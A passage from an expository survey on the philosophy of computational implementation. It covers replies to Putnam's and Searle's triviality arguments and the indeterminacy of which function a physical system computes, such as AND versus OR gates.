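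Schweizer is stricter than many scientists about sub-functions. He objects that describing the network that holds the eyes in place as an integrator specifies only its inputs and outputs, and that without the steps in between it isn't clear what computation the brain is supposed to carry out. He adds that we could map any number of algorithms onto those steps, but that doing so would explain nothing. The made-to-order middle map supports his point, since such an algorithm can always be found as long as different inputs lead to different inner states. Seung's model of the network goes further by describing what the cells do between input and output, so recordings from them could show that it is wrong.

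## Causal and counterfactual limits on the map

Putnam's map fits a rock for seven minutes, under the conditions that happened to hold then, while a calculator's map also covers sums that nobody has entered. The most common reply to the triviality arguments therefore requires the map to hold for states and inputs that never occurred. It also requires each state to cause the next one, not merely come before it.

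### Why the rock fails

An automaton's table contains entries such as "if A, then B". Chalmers reads such an entry as a strong conditional, which requires that if the system were in state a, however it got there, it would go into state b. A material conditional requires only that whenever the rock was actually in state a, it was in state b a minute later, so it is true even if the rock was never in state a.

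The rock fails this requirement even for the transitions it went through. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock might have gone into an exact state that belongs to neither a nor b. Putnam's being with unlimited mathematical ability can predict the next state only because it knows everything that will reach the rock from outside during the minute it is predicting. Chalmers objects that the being may use the laws of nature and the conditions in the first minute, but not the conditions in the next.

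The rock also fails to match transitions that don't occur during the run. Suppose the automaton's full table is A → B, B → A, C → D and D → A. A run that starts in A never reaches C or D, so Putnam's construction doesn't specify which states of the rock stand for them. We could pick some, but we would have no reason to think the state we picked for C would lead to the one we picked for D. The rock matches only a trace of the automaton, the list of states the automaton passes through on one run.

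Putnam had answered a related objection by arguing that counterfactuals depend on a vague idea of which possible situations most resemble the actual one. Chalmers replies that his conditionals don't involve resemblance, because they require state b to follow state a in all situations, or perhaps most, just as the law of gravity holds in situations very unlike our own.

Causation matters because one state can regularly come before another without producing it. Suppose a radio signal resets a station clock every minute. The display 10:05 always follows 10:04, but the signal causes both. If someone moves the display to 10:30 by hand at 10:05, it will show 10:06 a minute later, not 10:31. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example of a rock that warms one degree at a time on a sunny morning. We could let alternate temperatures stand for 0 and 1, but the sun warms the rock,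 so one temperature doesn't cause the next. The map also fails counterfactually, because a rock at the same temperature in the evening would cool.

### A clock and a dial

Chalmers then shows that strong conditionals are easier to satisfy than they look. He considers a system with a clock and a dial. A clock is any part that reliably passes through a series of different states whatever happens around it, and a dial is any part that stays in whichever of its many states we put it in. He thinks most physical systems contain both. Marks on a rock could serve as a dial, and steady radioactive decay might serve as a clock.

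Such a system implements every automaton without inputs. For the four-state automaton above, we can assign the states like this:

| | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dial at 1 | A | B | A | B |
| Dial at 2 | C | D | A | B |

If the dial is at 1, the system goes through A, B, A, B. If someone had set the dial to 2 at the start, it would have started in C and moved to D. Every line of the automaton's table is now true as a strong conditional, including lines the actual run never uses. The last column needs a successor, so Chalmers assumes a clock with an endless series of states, which he considers fairly realistic.

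Chalmers attributes this result to the automata's lack of inputs. Without inputs, each state has exactly one successor, so the state table describes only one or more chains of states that end in loops. A clock can follow any chain, and a dial can select which one. Chalmers thinks nothing so simple could describe a mind, since a wind-up toy could go through the same series of states as a person, but the person would have behaved differently in different surroundings.

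An automaton with inputs needs a next state for each combination of current state and input. The clock and dial can't provide this because they move to the same next state whatever the input is. Replacing the clock with a record of all the inputs so far solves the problem. After the inputs 1, 1, 0, the record reads "110", and we let this stand for whichever state the automaton would have reached after those inputs. Different series of inputs leave different records, so no record has to stand for two states.

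A system with such a record and a dial therefore implements every automaton that has the same input-output behaviour. A device that always outputs 0 would implement Chalmers's prime tester if we attached something that stored its inputs, even though the stored inputs have no effect on the output. Chalmers considers requiring the states to be causally relevant to what the system does, but the inner states of a genuine prime tester wouldn't affect its output either, since it outputs 0 whatever it finds.

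### Components that vary independently

He solves this by describing computations as combinatorial-state automata. The state of such an automaton is a list of components, each with its own value, like the squares on a Turing machine's tape. A rule determines each component's next value from the input and the current values of all components. To implement the automaton, a system must have a distinct physical region for each component, and every transition must hold as a strong conditional.

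A combinatorial automaton with ten two-valued components has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 joint states, so with two possible inputs, 2,048 conditionals must hold. An ordinary automaton with 1,024 states and two inputs has just as many conditionals. The new requirement is stricter because it leaves the interpreter fewer choices. The interpreter can choose a separate group of physical states for each of the ordinary automaton's 1,024 states, but can choose only two groups for each of the combinatorial automaton's ten regions. Those twenty groups determine all 1,024 joint states, and all 2,048 conditionals must be true of them.

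A smaller case shows why a rock is unlikely to meet these conditions. Suppose an automaton has two components that exchange values at every step, so that (0, 1) becomes (1, 0), and we try to implement it with two parts of a rock, each containing its own clock. The first part goes from physical state r to r′ regardless of the second part's state. But r′ must stand for 0 if the second part stood for 0, and for 1 if it stood for 1. No map can assign both values to r′. To implement the automaton, the parts would have to affect each other as the rule describes.

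Giving each part its own record of the inputs doesn't help, because the parts still wouldn't respond to each other. An implementation made after the fact could succeed only if every part copied the complete records of all the others at every step. With three parts, the system would triple in size at every step and reach about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size after a hundred steps. Chalmers concludes that no physically possible system is likely to work like this.

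He still wants to exclude the imaginary system, since it seems to lack the right structure despite its size. He suggests requiring a single uniform mechanism behind each transition, but leaves open how to define one. Even so, in a note added to *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, an earlier statement of his account, he describes himself as "still largely sympathetic" with its views.

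### Copeland's honest models

Jack Copeland, who proved a version of Searle's claim about the wall, adds a limit on how we may arrive at a map. On his view, a device computes if a formal description of an algorithm and its supporting architecture is an honest model of the device. An honest model must get the counterfactuals right and must not use labels made up after the fact to fit the computation.

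According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Copeland thinks we should first identify states and transitions in the physical system. We then choose a computational description, which fixes the map, and use it to generate later states. Putnam and Searle choose the computation first and construct the map last. Copeland objects that this leaves whoever constructs the map to generate the later states, which the computational description should do.

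A ban on maps made after the fact rules out Putnam's rock and Searle's wall, and it seems to rule out Cummins's table for turning an adding machine into a multiplier. But "after the fact" can't simply mean "later", because someone who works through an automaton on paper could write the map for a clock and dial a year in advance. Archaeologists who dig up a calculator can find the right map only after they have watched it run.

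A better test is whether the map gives correct results in cases that its maker hadn't worked out. The archaeologists' map does, because it is also correct for sums they have never tried. But someone must run the automaton for another step before they can extend the clock and dial map by one tick. This test explains what is wrong with the clock and dial map, but only by describing what a person had to do, and Chalmers wants implementation to be a fact about the system alone.

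Anderson and Piccinini (2024) propose a condition that doesn't mention the map's maker. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they require all the physical states that stand for one computational state to be equally informative about the course of the computation. The clock and dial appear to fail this condition. The settings "clock 1, dial 1" and "clock 3, dial 2" both stand for A, but we can infer only from the second that the automaton has already been through C and D. The condition is promising, though its users would have to specify which physical states to compare. Otherwise, a calculator could be wrongly disqualified because its chips were still slightly warm from its last sum.

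Systems that follow simple laws pose another difficulty. In *Does the Solar System Compute the Laws of Motion?*, Campbell and Yang say that philosophers usually take the counterfactual account to imply that every deterministic physical system computes some function. Copeland wants to keep the account without this implication. Honest labels and correct counterfactuals alone don't seem to be enough to do this, because an astronomer can decide in advance which positions of the planets stand for which numbers, and the equations of motion will then give correct results for planets that start from other positions.

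### What counts as a separate part

In *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, Sprevak (2012) argues that Chalmers's account isn't general enough, leaves an important relation unclear and doesn't block the triviality arguments.

Chalmers claims that we can translate any computation into a combinatorial-state automaton, whose overall state is a list of the states of its components. For a Turing machine, the list would include the state of the head and the symbol on every square of the tape. Sprevak accepts that the translation produces the same outputs, but he thinks it loses information about how the machine works. If a Turing machine's head is on square 1 and the machine needs the symbol on square 15,000, the head must pass every square in between. In a combinatorial-state automaton, any component can depend directly on any other. The translation also puts the head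 and the tape in the same list, although engineers distinguish control from data.

We could add labels to the list to mark these differences, but each kind of computer would need its own labels, and the labels would then distinguish computers more than the list does. Miłkowski (2011) likewise finds the account too narrow for the behavioural sciences, where properties such as timing are crucial. Timing can distinguish the two kinds of multiplying machine, so a theory of implementation that omits it is incomplete. Chalmers's conditions could still be necessary, even if they need supplementing.

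Sprevak's second complaint is that Chalmers relies on a mapping between physical states and abstract ones without explaining what kind of relation a mapping is. The relation may require abstract objects to exist, or it may depend on minds. This is a fair question, but as Sprevak acknowledges, it also arises in other areas that use such mappings. It therefore gives us no particular reason to prefer a different account of computation.

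His third complaint concerns the central part of Chalmers's reply to Putnam. We can turn any list of values into a single number by using the values as exponents of successive primes. The list (1, 2, 1) becomes 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90, and we can recover the list by factorising 90. So every combinatorial-state automaton is an ordinary automaton in different notation. It is harder to implement only because it requires separate physical parts.

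Chalmers agrees that he needs this requirement. Without it, any system that implements the ordinary automaton would also implement the combinatorial version, even if it had no interacting parts, because we could define "the first component is 0" as the set of its states whose lists begin with 0.

Requiring each component to have its own physical region excludes some real computers. Several radio signals can occupy the same space at different frequencies. Some early computers stored data as pulses that travelled one behind another through a tube of mercury, and distinguished them by their timing. A modern computer may move a stored value to a different place in memory during a calculation. Chalmers mentions this last problem himself and suggests either a more flexible condition or a second stage that translates movable memory locations into fixed ones.

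Sprevak also argues that separate regions aren't enough. He divides an ordinary object into regions that touch, treats each region as an automaton, and interprets whatever happens at the borders as signals between them. He says it isn't hard to make the resulting transitions hold counterfactually, but he doesn't show how. The example of the two exchanging components suggests it is hard. If we changed the state of one region, its neighbour would have to respond correctly, and choosing the labels at the border freely can't make it do so.

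The examples from real computers are more damaging. If we replace "distinct region" with "independent property", we have to decide which properties count as independent parts. Sprevak would appeal to what the properties represent, so the choice of parts would depend on representational content.

### Natural states and circuits with two readings

Separate parts limit how we can group physical states, but we must still choose which states of each part to group together. Shagrir reports an extreme example in *Computation, implementation, cognition*. In 1990, Christopher Moore showed that the motion of a single particle bouncing between mirrors can contain a universal Turing machine, which can carry out any program. The binary digits of the particle's position encode the machine's tape and its table of instructions.

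Many philosophers therefore require the groups of physical states to be natural. Peter Godfrey-Smith asks that the states in a group be physically similar, and Matthias Scheutz takes the groups from an established physical theory such as circuit theory. Chalmers doubted that anyone could objectively distinguish natural groups from unnatural ones, but later tentatively accepted that the requirement has attractive features. His original doubt was reasonable because, as Sprevak points out, even a rock's electric charge can be the same across many very different arrangements of its particles.

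Shagrir shows that natural groups don't always determine a single computation. His example is an electrical gate with two inputs. It outputs more than 5 volts if both inputs are above 5 volts, less than 2.5 volts if both are below 2.5 volts, and between 2.5 and 5 volts in all other cases. If only voltages above 5 count as 1, the gate computes AND. If all voltages above 2.5 count as 1, it computes OR. Both readings group neighbouring voltages together, and both hold for every input.

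A second kind of gate computes AND on either reading. It outputs less than 2.5 volts if at least one input is below 2.5 volts, more than 5 volts if both are above 5, and a middle voltage otherwise. A chain of four gates that alternates between the two kinds, starting with the second, performs AND, AND, AND, AND on one reading and AND, OR, AND, OR on the other. Each gate has its own region and affects the next one, so the chain meets Chalmers's conditions under both readings. Shagrir thinks engineers could use such gates to build systems that implement two very complex automata at once.

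Scheutz's approach would identify a more detailed automaton in which each gate has three values. Anything that implements this automaton also implements both of the simpler ones, so the approach doesn't exclude either reading. If only the most detailed description counted, a circuit would no longer count as computing AND once we found a third stable voltage in it.

Shagrir agrees with Chalmers that few systems implement complex combinatorial-state automata, and he doesn't claim that a rock does. Chalmers accepts that one system may implement several automata, but says that computational descriptions would be empty only if every system implemented every automaton. Causal and counterfactual conditions are therefore quite a good answer to Putnam and Searle, but they aren't always enough to tell which of two computations a particular system performs.

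### Rescorla's undefined relation

Chalmers and Copeland try to define implementation in terms of other things. Rescorla, in *A Theory of Computational Implementation*, treats it as primitive, something we can clarify but shouldn't expect to define. On his view, a system implements a computational model if the model accurately describes it. To apply the view, we list the model's possible states and inputs, its rule for moving between states and its initial state, if it has one. We then check whether the system can be in those states and reliably follows the rule.

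He makes his argument through a story about a lift. An architect asks an engineer for a machine that follows a table with four buttons and four states. The door can be open or closed, and the lift can be on the first or second floor. The engineer delivers a stationary box with a door and a red light. The light is on for states labelled "first floor" in the table and off for those labelled "second floor". If the architect shuts the door and presses the button for up, the light goes out.

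In Rescorla's example, an engineer working for an architect builds a box with the same pattern of causes as the lift described in a table. The box matches the lift for every button in every state, but the architect fires the engineer because the table was about moving between floors. Rescorla concludes that matching a model's structure is necessary for implementing it but often isn't enough. In this case, there is no choice of interpretation function, because "on the second floor" can only stand for being on the second floor.

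This works well for models of lifts, traffic lights and robots, which engineers write in terms of specific physical states. Searle's wall can't implement the lift's table because it can't travel between floors. Rescorla also has a good answer to people who insist on a definition of implementation. Scientists use "force" and "virus" without defining them in other terms, and he sees no reason to hold computer science to a higher standard. Chalmers doesn't fully define implementation either, because he relies on our ability to translate programs into combinatorial-state automata.

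The view's main weakness is that it helps least where the triviality arguments are strongest. Rescorla acknowledges that some models have states with no nature beyond their place in the machine table. For these, he borrows conditions others have proposed, including counterfactuals, separate parts and natural groups. Many explanations of the mind involve states of this kind. If two psychologists disagree about whether a pattern of brain activity stands for a carried digit, treating implementation as primitive can't settle the disagreement.

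Rescorla expects scientific practice to settle what most models require of a system. Where it doesn't, he thinks scientists can decide. For example, a register in a model might correspond to a fixed place in a computer's memory or to an address whose physical location changes. The computer's designer can specify which, but a psychologist can't do the same for a brain.

### Computing relative to a labelling scheme

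In *Computation in Context*, Curtis-Trudel accepts that every sufficiently complex system implements every computational model, but denies that this makes claims about implementation trivial. He treats implementation as a relation between a system, a model and a labelling scheme. The scheme groups the system's physical states and then assigns a mathematical value to each group, like Egan's two maps combined.

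He compares this to an example from the philosopher Gottlob Frege. If someone hands us a pile of playing cards and asks for the number, we have to know what to count. The answer is fifty-two if we count cards and one if we count packs, and with enough ingenuity we could find a way of counting that gives almost any number. This doesn't make counting trivial, because once someone has asked how many cards there are, "fifty-two" is right and "fifty-one" is wrong.

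Similarly, for every method of finding a way through a maze, there may be some scheme under which a robot implements it. But if we fix a scheme suited to explaining how the robot moves, it implements a particular method, which we can use to predict its path. The purpose of a computer chip's design gives engineers good reasons to choose a particular scheme. They build a circuit to have one stable state near 0 volts and another at about 2 or 3 volts, and they group its states accordingly. For brains, Curtis-Trudel thinks that behaviour and known facts about neurons reduce the number of suitable schemes, while convenience may decide between those that remain.

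The account explains how computational claims can be informative without a general ban on strange maps. It also accommodates both Chalmers and his critics, since a scheme based on causes may suit one investigation and a scheme based on representation another. But fixing a scheme isn't enough to make it useful. Curtis-Trudel says that, given Putnam's labelling of the rock, we can predict that A will follow B. This holds only for the seven minutes Putnam used to construct the labelling. The rock never returns to those exact states, so the labelling doesn't apply to it after 12:07. A scheme that supports real predictions has to cover states nobody has observed, as Chalmers required.

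Another drawback of making implementation relative to a scheme is that a scheme designed for digital computers might not apply to brains, in which case brains wouldn't compute relative to that scheme. The same could be true of digital computers under a scheme designed for brains. Curtis-Trudel accepts this and expects that scientists can usually avoid misunderstandings by stating which scheme they use.

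He doubts that anyone can give an informative general rule for choosing a scheme. Lacking such a rule matters little when the alternatives are as bizarre as Putnam's, but it matters more for a circuit like Shagrir's, where both ways of grouping the voltages are simple and hold for every input. If both also suit the investigation, we can choose the more convenient one, but the account gives us no further reason to say that the circuit computes AND rather than OR.

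## One causal structure, several functions

Shagrir's gate with three voltage ranges meets every causal condition and still fits two logical functions, because the middle range can be grouped with either of the other two. Ordinary gates are ambiguous too, but for a different reason, since most have only two stable voltages and no middle range to regroup.

Fresco, Copeland and Wolf, in *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, describe a gate with two inputs. It outputs a high voltage, between 1.0 and 1.5 volts, if both inputs are in that range. Otherwise it outputs a low voltage, between 0.2 and 0.7 volts. In this table, T stands for true and F for false:

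| First input | Second input | Output | If high means true | If low means true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| low | low | low | F, F gives F | T, T gives T |
| low | high | low | F, T gives F | T, F gives T |
| high | low | low | T, F gives F | F, T gives T |
| high | high | high | T, T gives T | F, F gives F |

A gate whose output is high only when both inputs are high computes AND if high means true. If low means true, the same gate computes OR, because its output is low whenever at least one input is low.

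The inputs cause the output on either reading, and the table holds for inputs nobody has tried. The wires are separate parts, and each group consists of neighbouring voltages. So the causal and counterfactual conditions don't favour one reading over the other. According to Fresco and colleagues, the engineer Ralph Slutz gave essentially the same example in about 1950.

### Which functions are ambiguous

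Two logical functions are duals if exchanging true and false throughout the table of one gives the table of the other. AND and OR are duals, and so are XNOR and XOR, which outputs 1 when its inputs differ. If we swap the labels 0 and 1 on the circuit of three XNOR gates that tests whether a string of four digits has an even number of 1s, it becomes a circuit of three XOR gates that tests whether the number of 1s is odd.

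Some functions are their own duals. NOT turns true into false and false into true, so swapping the two values in both its input and output leaves the function unchanged. This swap is an automorphism of NOT, just as swapping 1 and 2 is an automorphism of addition modulo 3. A NOT gate therefore computes NOT whichever of its two voltages represents true.

Fresco and Miłkowski, in *Mechanistic Computational Individuation without Biting the Bullet*, point out that the ambiguity affects twelve of the sixteen possible gates with two inputs. With more inputs, self-dual functions quickly become rare:

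| Inputs | Possible functions | Self-dual functions | Share that are self-dual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 1 in 4 |
| 3 | 256 | 16 | 1 in 16 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 256 | 1 in 256 |
| 5 | about 4.3 billion | 65,536 | 1 in 65,536 |

This is because reversing all the inputs of a self-dual function must reverse its output. Choosing the output for 0, 0, 1, for example, also determines the output for 1, 1, 0.

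Fresco and colleagues use this result to answer the suggestion that only small and uninteresting systems are ambiguous. The answer is good, but the functions that engineers build and brains may compute are not a random sample of all possible functions. For instance, one column of binary addition takes two digits and a carry, and produces a digit to write down and a carry for the next column. Both outputs are self-dual. The inputs 1, 0 and 1 add up to two, so we write 0 and carry 1. Reversing every input gives 0, 1 and 0, which add up to one, so we write 1 and carry 0.

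A circuit built only from self-dual components computes a self-dual function, so a row of such columns adds under both labellings. However, the first column usually has no carry coming in, so its carry-in wire stays low. If low means 1, this wire always adds one to the total. For example, when a four-column adder computes 3 + 4 = 7 on the usual reading, swapping the labels makes the same voltages stand for inputs of 12 and 11 and an output of 24. On this reading, the adder computes n + m + 1.

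Systems whose states vary smoothly can be ambiguous too. Fresco and colleagues imagine a box whose output voltage is always the sum of its two input voltages. The box adds if each voltage stands for its number of volts, but it multiplies if each stands for the logarithm of a number, as lengths do on a slide rule. The box itself gives us no reason to prefer either reading.

### Moving the boundary

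With the three-range gate, we can leave low as 0 and high as 1 and still change the function. Here is its full table, where "middle" means 2.5 to 5 volts. One input runs down the side and the other along the top:

| | Low | Middle | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Low** | low | middle | middle |
| **Middle** | middle | middle | middle |
| **High** | middle | middle | high |

If the middle state counts as 0, the device computes AND, because the only 1 in the table is in the bottom right corner. If it counts as 1, the device computes OR, because the only 0 is in the top left corner. The choice is which states to group together, and Egan's realization function specifies that grouping. With the ordinary gate, the groups stay the same and only the values assigned to them change.

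Where the boundary is drawn can even determine whether a device adds. *Individuation Without Representation* (Dewhurst, 2016) discusses a device of Shagrir's that sends the same two inputs to the gate above and to another three-range gate. The other gate outputs a high voltage if exactly one input is high, a low voltage if both are low, and a middle voltage otherwise. If middle counts as 0, the two gates compute AND and XOR, which together add two binary digits. For 1 + 1, AND gives 1 and XOR gives 0, which together make 10, or two in binary. If middle counts as 1, both gates compute OR, so their outputs always match and the device no longer adds.

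Two interpretations can assign a system the same function but different digits. One kind of gate in the four-gate chain that Shagrir describes computes AND whether we count middle voltages as 0 or as 1. If both inputs to such a gate are at 3 volts, its output is too. This is a case of 0 AND 0 giving 0 if we count the middle voltage as 0, and of 1 AND 1 giving 1 if we count it as 1. So even if we know which function a system computes, we may not know which input it has just received.

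### Relabelling a circuit with steps

Inner states can distinguish a machine that multiplies by partial products from one that multiplies by repeated addition, so they might also remove this ambiguity. We can test this with a two-gate circuit.

The first gate takes wires A and B and makes an inner wire, D, high only if both are high. The second gate takes D and C and makes its output high if at least one of them is high. If high means 1 on every wire, the first gate computes AND, the second computes OR, and the circuit computes (A and B) or C.

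If we swap the labels on every wire, each gate computes the dual of its former function. The circuit then computes (A or B) and C.

We can also swap the labels on D alone. D now stands for 1 unless A and B are both 1, so the first gate computes NAND, the opposite of AND. The output is 1 if D is 0 or C is 1, so the second gate computes "if D then C". The whole circuit still computes (A and B) or C, because we haven't changed what its inputs and output stand for.

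| Labels | First gate | Second gate | Whole circuit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High is 1 on every wire | AND | OR | (A and B) or C |
| High is 0 on every wire | OR | AND | (A or B) and C |
| High is 0 on D only | NAND | if D then C | (A and B) or C |

Suppose A is high, B is low and C is high, which makes D low and the output high. In the first reading, 1 AND 0 gives 0, then 0 OR 1 gives 1. In the last, 1 NAND 0 gives 1, then "if 1 then 1" gives 1. Both readings meet the commuting condition at each gate for all eight possible inputs.

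Breaking the function into steps adds another choice, because D also needs a label. If a circuit has ten inner wires, they can be labelled in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. Each labelling gives a different account of the steps, but the function of the whole circuit stays the same.

This map contains only the rule that high is 0 on one wire, not the calculation we are looking for, unlike the made-to-order map we used to find partial products in a stored copy of "27, 32". We also can't choose between the readings by looking at timing or damage. If D gets stuck at a low voltage, the output follows C on both readings.

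We could require a voltage to stand for the same digit on every wire. This would make sense if the circuit stored the value of D and later used it as an input on A. But under this rule we could still swap the labels on all the wires at once. Designers also often let a low voltage mean 1 on some wires and 0 on others, which the rule would forbid.

The inner wire, D, still rules out some accounts of the steps. For example, (A and B) or C is logically equivalent to (A or C) and (B or C), but the circuit doesn't first work out A or C, because D doesn't depend on C under either labelling. The inner states limit what the steps could be, but they don't determine which labelling to use.

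### Systems that nobody designed

*What does it mean for a system to compute?* (Wolpert and Korbel, 2025) calls a map from a system's states to the variables of an abstract computer a "decoding map", and distinguishes constructed from non-constructed computers. For a constructed computer, such as a chip, an engineer chooses the decoding map first and then builds a device to fit it, so we can usually look up which voltage means 1. For a non-constructed computer, such as a brain, an ant colony or a single cell, scientists have to infer a map or impose one.

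The important difference between constructed and natural systems is whether anyone knows the right map in advance. If we found an alien computer with its instruction manual, we would know its map even though no human had built it. Wolpert and Korbel admit that the distinction isn't sharp. If someone altered a turbulent flow so that it carried out a chosen computation, it would count as constructed, though much of it would still be natural.

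A designer's choice of map helps only if the device fits that map, as Cummins's failed bridge program showed. When several maps fit, as with AND and OR, the designer's choice gives us a reason to prefer one, but a brain has no designer, so we lack that reason there.

Wolpert and Korbel also argue that many systems fit infinitely many computations. Their argument uses a universal Turing machine, which takes a description of a program p together with data x, and outputs whatever p would output for x. If a natural system works like such a machine, some of its states encode pairs (p, x), and whenever it starts in one of them, the first output state it reaches encodes p(x).

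We can now fix one program, such as one that squares numbers. We consider only the starting states that encode this program, and read each one as standing for the data alone. The state that encoded (squaring, 5) now stands for 5, and the system goes from it to a state that stands for 25. Under this decoding map, the system squares numbers. We can do the same for any of the infinitely many other programs.

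This argument covers only inputs and outputs, though Wolpert and Korbel say that with more work it extends to the steps in between. It also shows a weaker kind of ambiguity than the AND/OR gate does. The two readings of the gate are rival accounts of the same run, because they cover exactly the same voltages. The maps for squaring and doubling use different starting states, much as a laptop starts in a different state depending on which program we load, so they describe different runs. In Wolpert and Korbel's case, the competing descriptions of a single run are "it squares 5" and "it runs the squaring program on 5", and most people would accept both.

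They add that even systems that aren't universal generally fit many computations. Their framework identifies all the computations a system could be performing, without singling one out. Philosophers who want a single answer have looked for it in what the system's states represent and in what the system is for.

### Choosing by content

Sprevak argued in 2010 that we can't tell whether a gate computes AND or OR until we know whether 5 volts represents true or false. Shagrir's robot arm example supports the same conclusion. The gate in his example outputs a low voltage only if both inputs are low. If high input voltages represent pressure on the left and right sides of the arm's gripping surface, and a high output represents pressure on at least one side, the gate computes OR. If low input voltages represent pressure instead, and a low output represents pressure on both sides, the same gate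 computes AND.

In his 2022 book, Shagrir uses representation both to distinguish computers from other things and to help determine which computation each computer performs. He allows representational content to come from different sources. A laptop's states get at least part of their content from its users, but most people think brain states have content without anyone interpreting them.

This view fits how scientists usually explain behaviour, but it needs a theory of content that doesn't depend on which function the system computes. Cummins's theory can't provide this, because he holds that a state represents something only relative to a target function, and both target functions fit. Shagrir acknowledges that no theory of mental content is fully satisfactory yet. Dewhurst worries about a circle in which computational structure and content determine each other.

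The robot example has another weakness. In the first set-up, low voltages have content too, since they represent the absence of pressure. If 1 stands for absence, the gate computes AND, because it signals no pressure on the surface exactly when there is none on the left and none on the right. To get OR, Shagrir also needs the convention that 1 stands for the presence of pressure. That convention is natural, but once we know what all the voltages represent, AND and OR may just be two descriptions of the same arrangement.

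Some philosophers give content a smaller role. According to Shagrir, Michael Rescorla thinks that in the study of cognition, content helps determine what a system computes, but that this is not generally so in computer science. On this view, not every computing device needs to have content, but a theory of cognition would still have to explain where content comes from.

### Choosing by purpose

In *Computing Mechanisms*, Piccinini (2007) tries to define a computing mechanism without appealing to content, as one whose function is to produce strings of output from strings of input according to a general rule. By "function" he means a purpose, as when biologists say the heart's function is to pump blood and not to make a noise. He leaves it to biologists and engineers to discover these purposes by studying the systems.

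One advantage of this account is that it explains how a machine can make mistakes. If a machine is supposed to compute f and outputs something else, it has miscomputed. If we considered only causes, we might have to say that a broken adding machine was correctly computing some other function.

To find out what a mechanism is for, Piccinini looks at its immediate surroundings. In an animal, these extend only to the sensory receptors and muscle fibres. Fresco, Artiga and Wolf (2024), in *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation*, argue that we sometimes need to look further. They connect a three-range circuit to a robotic arm. A low output moves the arm by less than 45 degrees, a middle output by 45 to 90, and a high output by more than 90. We could measure every voltage and angle and still not know whether the middle position counts as a movement.

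Piccinini answers that a system usually performs its "maximal task", the one that uses all the differences among its inputs and outputs. On that view, the circuit computes a function with three values. Fresco, Artiga and Wolf doubt that systems always do this, and propose looking beyond the movement to what it achieves. If the arm lifts a barrier for pedestrians, who can get past once it has risen 45 degrees, the middle position counts as open and the circuit computes OR. If the barrier is for lorries, which need more than 90 degrees, only the highest position counts as open and the circuit computes AND.

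This is a good way to choose a boundary when the purpose is clear. But one barrier may serve both pedestrians and lorries, and then going by purpose gives two functions. The approach also makes computation depend on things outside the computer. Fresco, Artiga and Wolf hold that nothing computes outside a functional context, so if an object exactly like a calculator formed by chance on an empty planet, it would compute nothing.

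Shagrir objects that we can regroup the surroundings as well, for example by counting a small arm movement either as movement or as no movement. We could prevent this by specifying the movements in exact physical terms, but then a robot with metal arms could never perform the same computation as a person, because their arms are made of different materials.

Purpose doesn't determine the labels either. Fresco, Artiga and Wolf acknowledge that we can still swap 0 and 1 after choosing the boundary. They quote Piccinini's view that such relabelling is "a purely observer-dependent maneuver" which doesn't change what the system can do. He seems to be right about the barrier. "It opens if both drivers press the button" and "it stays shut if either driver doesn't press" describe the same barrier, though one uses AND and the other uses OR.

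### Computation without logic

Dewhurst accepts that nothing physical makes a gate an AND gate rather than an OR gate, and concludes that the difference isn't part of the computation. On his view, if one engineer uses a gate for AND and another uses an identical gate for OR, the two gates perform the same computation, and "AND" and "OR" are descriptions we add afterwards.

Dewhurst still wants to distinguish the gate from its mirror image, which outputs a low voltage only if both inputs are low. Either gate could serve as an AND gate by itself. But if both are in one system and each gets one high input and one low input, the original outputs a low voltage and the mirror image outputs a high one. We can therefore tell them apart without deciding what the voltages mean. Similarly, he says that the full table for a three-range gate already describes its computation, so we don't need to choose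 a boundary.

A drawback of Dewhurst's account is that devices that seem to do the same thing no longer count as computing the same thing. An adder with two voltage ranges and an adder with three have different tables, so on his account they perform different computations. He admits that the argument might even imply that no two devices are computationally equivalent, since any two devices differ physically in some way. He considers letting experts decide which differences matter, but calls the problem serious and isn't sure how to solve it.

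Fresco and Miłkowski think he can avoid it. They compare only how many distinct digits two systems use, how many processing units they have, and how the inputs relate to the outputs. Small differences in voltage then don't matter, and a hydraulic gate can be equivalent to an electrical one. They mention the IBM 709 and 7090, which had the same circuit logic diagrams although the 709 used tubes and the 7090 used transistors.

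But if we ignore which voltage is which, the gate and its mirror image have the same pattern too. Each outputs one digit only when both inputs are that digit. Fresco and Miłkowski distinguish them by how they fit into a larger system. This doesn't distinguish a complete machine from its mirror image, because neither is part of anything larger. A circuit for (A and B) or C would then perform the same computation as a circuit for (A or B) and C, even though an engineer who ordered one would not accept the other.

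Computational theories that leave out the interpretation function are still attracting supporters. Shagrir lists several philosophers who take this approach, including Colin Klein in a forthcoming article, but objects that leaving out the function doesn't remove the ambiguity about how to group physical states.

### Accepting more than one function

Fresco, Copeland and Wolf see no need to resolve the ambiguity. They say that the box that sums voltages both adds and multiplies. They speculate that brains benefit from such ambiguity, because a single group of cells could serve several tasks, each using a different one of its functions.

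Fresco, Copeland and Wolf's main biological example is the lobula giant movement detector, a neuron in the locust that responds to objects on a collision course with the insect. Its firing peaks when the object's image reaches a certain size on the retina, and this usually makes the locust try to escape. Signals from three branches of the neuron merge in one zone. They argue that this zone can be interpreted as adding the signals or, if the signals represent logarithms, as multiplying the corresponding numbers.

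They conclude that scientists who want to explain the escape by multiplication need evidence from outside the merging zone, such as neighbouring structures that turn quantities into logarithms before they reach it. Showing that the neuron's behaviour fits multiplication isn't enough, because it also fits addition. Researchers could say only that the neuron either adds or multiplies, and this would still predict its output. But Fresco, Copeland and Wolf warn against a similar "AND or OR" explanation for gates, because it would end the investigation too early.

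Their view avoids having to find a hidden fact that makes one reading correct, but it makes "this system computes AND" less informative. It also treats two different ideas as one. If the box adds and multiplies, both descriptions are true, but if there is no fact about which function it computes, neither description is definitely true on its own. Copeland and Shagrir (2026), in *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, a book with the same title as the earlier article, use the second idea and define a system as indeterminate when it potentially computes several functions and there is no fact about which one it is actually computing.

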